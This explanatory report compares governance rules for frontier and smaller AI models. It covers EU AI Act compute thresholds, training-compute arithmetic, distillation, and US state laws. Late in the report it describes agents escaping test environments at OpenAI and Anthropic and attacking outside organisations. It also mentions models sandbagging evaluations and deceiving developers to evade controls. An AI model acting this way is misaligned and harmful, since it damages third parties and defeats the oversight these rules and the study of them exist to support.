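# Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Models and for Smaller Foundation Models

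## Frontier models, smaller models and what is in dispute

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can use for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or sorting customer complaints. Making one takes a great deal of data and computing, and many products can run on a single model. Developers sell these models in several sizes. The largest cost the most to train and run, and they are subject to the strictest requirements. Their developers test them longer for dangerous abilities, protect them more closely against theft, and sometimes show them to a government before selling them widely. A cheaper model from the same company may need much less testing and protection. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how large that difference should be and what should determine it.

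European Union law calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The EU's AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because these criteria are hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a developer can check. Under this rule, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

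Most people now use foundation models that come in families. OpenAI launched three models together in the summer of 2026 under the name GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. At the end of July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, a tenth of what Terra costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggested using the models together, with Sol planning a piece of software and Luna writing and testing the well-specified parts.

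Its rival Anthropic has long sold Claude in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, named in order of poem length. IBM quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Sonnet was the middle model because a sonnet is a medium-sized poem. Anthropic's *Models overview* now places a fourth model, Fable 5.2, above them. A million output tokens cost $40 from Fable 5.2, $20 from Opus 5.5, $10 from Sonnet 5.5 and as little as $0.50 from Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume jobs such as classification.

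Developers replace their top models quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of OpenAI's range in September 2026. The name Sol then passed to a smaller model in the new generation. A rule that named tiers would have been out of date within three months, which is one reason rule-makers look for a quantity they can measure.

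### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends mostly on how many parameters the model has, which are the values that training adjusts, and how many tokens the model processes during training.

For each token, the model first runs forward to make a prediction. This costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the cost of the forward one. Two and four make six, so

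training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The Commission's guidelines adopt it, and researchers still use it, for instance in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale. Three hypothetical models show the range it covers.

| Illustrative model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
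|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Middle | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The small model is well above the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model. The middle model is above the EU's threshold for heavier duties, 10²⁵ FLOP, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. The large model takes about 167 times as much training compute as the small one.

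All three are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For those, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, counts only the active parameters. If only 50 billion of the large model's trillion parameters were active at a time, its training compute would drop to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the middle model and the EU's threshold.

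Later stages of training also add compute, but at a different rate per token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a problem and is trained to make rewarded attempts more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass that writes the attempt, two for a forward pass that compares it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the learning itself.

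A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time to train. At half of peak speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as the illustrative small model, which has eight times the parameters. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to training compute. The Commission accepts either method of estimating compute, provided the developer believes the figure is accurate to within 30 per cent.

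### What "frontier" means

Nobody disputes that a frontier model is an advanced one. The trouble starts with the yardstick.

Many writers define the frontier by comparison with other models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a more exact definition in *Our mission*, where a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both models and whole systems (a model plus the software and tools around it) that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton,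 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

Under any of these definitions, a model can stop being a frontier model even if nobody changes it, and a cheap model can qualify as one. OpenAI says that Luna, its least expensive GPT-5.6 model, performs at the level of models that were frontier-class a year earlier, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold set by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition would miss a model trained on specialised data that scores badly on general benchmarks but might be dangerous in one field.

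Legislators have mostly preferred to define frontier models by training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, gives practical reasons for this: compute is a single quantity that others can verify, and developers can estimate it before training starts, in time to prepare. It also cautions that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, strong models can fall below a compute threshold that would once have covered them.

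Others would test models directly for dangerous abilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, used both ability and training compute to decide which models to cover. Its main definition covered large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, even if the models had safeguards against such use. Until officials could write detailed criteria, the order instead covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

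California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, changed in scope between drafts partly because "or" became "and". The May version covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and covered new models above 10²⁶ FLOP *and* above $100 million in training cost. The May version would have covered more models as methods improved, while the final version would have exempted more as computing grew cheaper.

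Companies use capability tests in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for deciding how to handle severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), these frameworks usually contain a capability threshold, an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. A second threshold determines whether training or deployment is acceptable.

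The choice of definition matters most for small, capable models. If the illustrative small model matched the best models of a year ago, Brundage and colleagues would call it frontier, even though its training compute would be a fourteenth of the EU's threshold.

### How small models become strong, and how developers test and release them

Distillation is one way to make a small model more capable. A developer trains it on the outputs of a larger model, and it picks up abilities it would have learned less well from raw text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate private training data counts towards the small model's total, but the compute used to train the larger model does not. If the small illustrative model were distilled from the large one, its total would exclude the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the large one.

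Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computing a model uses each time it answers. Answering needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so the small illustrative model uses 1/125 as much compute per token as the large one. It can therefore write 12,500 tokens of reasoning with the compute the large model needs for 100 tokens. Models now do much of their work in such reasoning, and OpenAI reports test results for GPT-5.6 as curves across levels of effort.

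Red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a model do harm or to get around its safeguards. When developers release a model, they report these tests, their risk findings and the model's protections in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, Terra and Luna together and records more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of request. The protections vary within the family. OpenAI fitted Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

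Safeguards of that kind depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own machines, where the developer can no longer filter its answers or take it back. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to closed models partly for this reason.

### What the duties are

Documentation duties are the lightest and apply to smaller models than other duties do. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, though some open-source releases are exempt from this last duty. For models that the law presumes to carry "systemic risk", chiefly those above the compute threshold, the AI Act also requires providers to evaluate and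 mitigate severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluations include dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network.

Release review, in which a government or an independent evaluator examines a model before general release, is the requirement that affects launch dates most directly. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the GPT-5.6 models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it then began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The preview included Luna as well as Sol, so the general release of the cheapest model was delayed along with that of the flagship. OpenAI documented the next generation differently, describing the smaller GPT-6 Sol and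 GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

### Four views and the questions between them

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers for heavier duties into four groups, and a view has formed around each.

- Duties should follow training compute, because a developer can estimate it in advance and it rises with capability.
- Duties should follow the size of the developer, because a large company can bear costs that would sink a small one.
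- Duties should follow measured capability, because a model's abilities determine what harm it could do.
- Duties should follow use, because harm depends on where people put a model to work and how many of them rely on it.

These views differ on timing as much as on principle. A company knows its revenue at any time and can estimate compute before training, but it can test a finished model only after training and learns how people use it only after release. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer that discovers after deployment that it falls under a rule can hardly go back and change how it handled its training data. However, outsiders can repeat a capability test, while checking a compute figure may mean monitoring the machines.

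The rest of the disagreement is largely about facts. The case for compute thresholds is weaker if distillation and long reasoning have weakened the link between training compute and danger. Exempting small developers makes most sense if compliance is expensive for them and their models are seldom dangerous. Supporters of capability tests have to say whether every model in a family needs the full set, or whether a developer can clear Luna by showing that it is weaker than Sol. If a government examines models before release, developers and the customers who have planned products around a launch date need to know how long that will take. Developers and customers must also decide how much delay and expense a given reduction in risk is worth, and a business that uses Haiku to sort invoices may answer differently from one that gives Fable free access to its computer systems.

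## The view that duties should follow training compute

Governments that wanted to single out the riskiest models turned first to training compute. President Biden's order used it in 2023, and the EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold that still applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes the case in detail. Legislators have to decide who owes duties before anyone knows what the next generation of models will be able to do, so the article proposes compute as a first filter. A threshold picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and testing then shows how dangerous they are. A model just over the threshold may well turn out to be harmless, but on this view the rule is still useful because it ensures that someone competent checks.

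### The case for compute

The filter works only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute, data and parameters to its error in predicting text it has not seen. The error falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities improve too, but in jumps that are harder to predict. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, for example, the early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

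Defenders of compute thresholds argue that unexpected jumps in ability support their view, because testers can look only for abilities that somebody has thought of, whereas a developer always knows that a training run is larger than the last one. Some researchers reply that the jumps are an artefact of scoring, because steady improvement at arithmetic looks sudden if an answer counts only when every digit is right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* answers that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. Critics could still argue that a finer score that improved smoothly might let developers forecast the jump from smaller models. The paper doubts that the right score would be easy to choose or to relate to the outcome that matters.

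The argument from timing is harder to answer. A developer that knows before training which rules will apply can, for instance, tighten its cybersecurity before there is a finished model to steal. If the rules depend on a capability test, the developer finds out which apply only after it has paid for training.

Compute is also a count of operations, so it can be compared across different hardware. Cloud companies already bill by the hour of chip time, so a regulator could check a developer's figure against its invoices. This would be fairly simple to administer because there are only a handful of large cloud providers. But the industry has no standard for what to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run (the long first stage of training on broad data) and leave out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. Two honest developers could therefore report different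 totals for the same model unless the law specifies what to include.

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training with less compute, but this generally produces a weaker model, which companies at the frontier especially want to avoid. Developers are more likely to evade the threshold by counting compute in misleading ways, splitting up the work, outsourcing it or renting data centres in a country with looser rules. Some proposals would therefore have regulators monitor compute use below the threshold as well.

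A high threshold also exempts almost all developers, including university departments, because few can afford to train a model that exceeds it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. However, as computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a fixed number of operations, so a fixed threshold exempts fewer of them. California's SB 1047 included a $100 million cost test to address this.

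*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that a model's abilities correspond more closely to risk than its training compute does, and recommends testing models above the compute threshold for dangerous abilities. But it objects to making test results the only trigger for duties. A score can be too high because the questions leaked into the training data, and it can shift with small changes in the questions' wording. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, which a better prompt or later training could bring out. Evaluators may also disagree, and if a legal duty depended on the score, a developer could train its model to do badly on purpose.

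### What a compute threshold misses

Some dangerous models take very little compute to train. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. A compute threshold low enough to cover specialised tools like this would also cover many harmless models. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's order, avoids that problem, but outsiders can hardly check how much of a model's training data was biological.

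A second gap is training done after the main run. According to estimates in the article, current methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at far lower cost. One remedy is to lower the threshold by a safety margin. If a regulator was worried about models as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and not enhanced afterwards, a 5-fold margin would put the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 30-fold margin would put it at about 3 × 10²⁴. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ falls between the two.

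Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold outdated, so the article argues that regulators should be able to revise it quickly. Others have proposed counting "effective compute", which would adjust for progress in methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and it would not reflect improvements in safeguards, which might justify raising a threshold even as models become more capable.

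Compute could matter in court even where no statute mentions it. A judge deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm might treat a very large training run as one sign that the model could do serious damage, and so expect the developer to have taken more care.

### Two lines in EU law

The AI Act writes this filter into law with two training compute thresholds, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has another company develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU and companies that offer the model only through an app or an online connection.

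Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, records that the Commission first suggested 10²² FLOP for the lower threshold, its rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains the final figure of 10²³ FLOP as the compute that developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The category may still exclude a narrow model above the threshold or include a versatile one below it.

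The higher threshold triggers the heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore carries systemic risk. This presumption can be wrong, and the Act provides a way to correct each kind of error.

If a model above the threshold is weaker than its compute suggests, the provider can try to rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can include its arguments in that notification. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end when it tells the provider of its decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. A provider that delays its safety work while waiting for an answer therefore takes a risk, even if it expects the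 Commission to agree.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model if the model is more capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can base its decision on the model's impact on the EU market as well as on its capabilities.

These two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A provider that thinks the law wrongly covers its model has a strong reason to object and holds the evidence. When the law wrongly omits a model, the Commission or the panel has to notice, and the provider may never have run the tests that would reveal the problem because it had no duty to. The threshold is therefore more likely to miss a strong small model than to burden a weak large one for long.

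The Commission must also adjust the threshold itself when technology makes that necessary, using a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The act cannot take effect for three months unless the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments both say sooner that they have no objection, and either body can extend the wait by another three months. In 2026, OpenAI replaced its flagship model in less time than that.

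### What providers on each side of the line must do

Article 53 of the Act contains most of the duties that apply to every provider, and Article 55 contains most of the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models have lighter duties under Article 53.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
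|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission about the model | No | No | Yes |
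| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing here means roughly the same as red-teaming. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training and testing, and the computing and energy it used. Companies that build on the model get a separate file describing the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and data origins.

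The open-source exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the provider does not charge for it and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. Models above the upper compute threshold do not qualify. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may deserve a lower threshold for some duties, since others can train them further and nobody can recall them. The EU, by contrast, exempts smaller open models from some duties on the ground that openness supports research and already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide.

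The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework and to reporting on each model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

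Signing the code of practice is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission in some other adequate way that it meets the same duties, and Meta chose that course, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

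### Distilled, compressed and modified models

The Act adds up all the compute a developer uses before release to improve the model's abilities, including compute for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Counting this way matters most for the smaller models in a family.

Suppose the illustrative small model from the previous section, with 8 billion parameters and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training, was trained partly on text generated by the large model. The large model has a trillion parameters, so it uses about 2 × 10¹² operations to generate each token. Generating a trillion tokens of private training data would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as training the small model. All of that compute would count toward the small model's total, bringing it to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model would cross the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the large model generated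 more than about 4.6 trillion tokens. Since the compute used to train the large model does not count, a developer can usually distil a capable small model and remain well below the threshold.

Developers can also shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This adds almost no training compute. On the most natural reading of the cumulative rule, a quantised copy keeps the original's compute total, because the original training produced its parameters. A quantised version of a systemic-risk model would then still count as a systemic-risk model, while a distilled model of similar size and ability might not.

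Companies often adapt models they did not make. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new data it used. The threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the small illustrative model and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the large one.

The rule keeps ordinary fine-tuning free of these duties, as the Commission wants, but it fits poorly with the evidence on later training. If methods that need little compute can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute, a company could greatly strengthen a model while using far less than a third of its original compute. Because the limit rises with the original model's compute, a company could use 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the large model, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming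 a provider. California's SB 1047 set a fixed limit instead, and would have treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning.

### The three illustrative models under the rules

The small model's training compute falls between the two thresholds. Its developer must meet the documentation and copyright duties but need not test the model for dangerous abilities. If the model is released as genuinely open source, the developer needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. The developer would have more duties if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

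The middle model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls under the presumption. It resembles Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among those at or above 10²⁵. Its cumulative training compute passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the main run. But the two weeks for notifying the Commission start earlier, because a developer that has planned for 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens already knows that the total will exceed the threshold. Releasing the model openly would not reduce any of the duties. The developer's best chance of avoiding them is to argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which becomes easier as more capable models appear.

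The large model has more than three times the compute of the middle one but the same duties. The EU has no higher tier, although some American proposals do. For instance, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training.

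The mixture-of-experts version of the large model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be subject only to the lighter duties unless the Commission designated it. Without that designation, the filter would apply heavier duties to the middle model even if the middle model was less capable.

### The 2026 amendment and the first enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses. The amendments took effect on 27 July and did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The EU rewrote only one paragraph in the chapter on those models, about codes of practice. It now requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the member states' AI Board.

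The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, demand access to these systems and impose fines. A company that sells both a model and a chatbot based on it will therefore deal mostly with one regulator.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines on compute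 do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The first cases are likely to concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) got out of test environments at both companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

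Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so it may not apply to them. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, while legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The Commission's own account of the duties gives some support to the broader reading, since under it providers must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A ruling for the companies would weaken the argument from timing. Regulators would still know early which models were coming, but the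 Act would give them little say over what a developer did with a model before releasing it.

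## The view that duties should follow the size of the developer

Some American writers would regulate the company itself, because rules written for models on the market fit in-house testing poorly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets out this view in detail. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

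An entity-based rule applies to companies based on their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research, and its duties can extend to everything those companies do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative clause for developers that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plan to in the current one.

### The case for regulating the company

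Some of the worst failures at an AI developer would have little to do with the size of any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch one. Rules about how the company handles its models would not cover these failures.

Models can also be more dangerous when used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Using the two together could create serious risks even if neither posed them alone. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one big model just because each took less compute to train. If they are right, a developer cannot fully assess a small model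 without considering what else it will run alongside.

Supporters of this view mainly compare AI to banking. American regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. But they approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Supporters see AI as more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep watching for them.

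A rule for companies also avoids some arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a duty to report on each "new" one is hard to define. A regulated company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, and disclose major decisions between reports.

The last argument is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, because writing a safety framework takes some effort however much a company earns. A hypothetical $5 million compliance programme would absorb 1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 10 per cent at one earning $50 million. A high spending threshold, like a high compute threshold, spares start-ups and university laboratories and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that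 five to ten American firms were at the frontier in 2025.

Another company-level proposal, described in the legal publication Lawfare, would create an industry self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The rules could be appealed to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering the idea. Critics expect either that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle the industry.

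### Three state laws with the same two tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the approaches, for example by covering only companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and spend more than a certain amount each year. Three states have passed laws of roughly this kind, though they use revenue instead of spending.

California's SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed SB 1047, came first and has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original applied to models that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million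 in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, drops the cost test and uses California's definitions.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

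All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A frontier developer with no revenue of its own is therefore large if it belongs to a supermarket chain with revenue above $500 million.

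Whether a developer counts as large can depend on whether the test uses revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and earns $100 million, but the states would treat it as small. The states would treat a profitable manufacturer that spends $400 million on AI and trains one model above 10²⁶ FLOP as large, but the clause would not cover it. Research spending seems to be the better indicator of who is working at the frontier, though revenue is easier to check and a better indicator of who can afford to comply.

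| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about following their own framework |
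| Protect whistleblowers | California and Illinois | Same, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | No | New York and Illinois |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | No | Illinois from 2028 |

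### What the duties amount to

The basic transparency report covers only the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A start-up can complete it without discussing the model's risks. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

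Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

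A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer tests for abilities that could lead to such harm, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover how the developer uses its models internally. These requirements are the part of the laws closest to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, because they apply to conduct that no customer sees.

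However, each developer decides what its framework contains. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The state laws do penalise large developers for breaking their published frameworks, which should make it harder to back away from commitments quietly but may also encourage companies to promise less.

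The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. AI agents that escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's computers might therefore go unreported if nobody was hurt. All three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

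California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Employees who win a lawsuit can recover legal fees. Illinois has similar protection, but MultiState notes that New York's final text left out both whistleblower rules and audits.

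The largest addition in Illinois is the audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have experience using experts in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and examines its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says qualified auditors may be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

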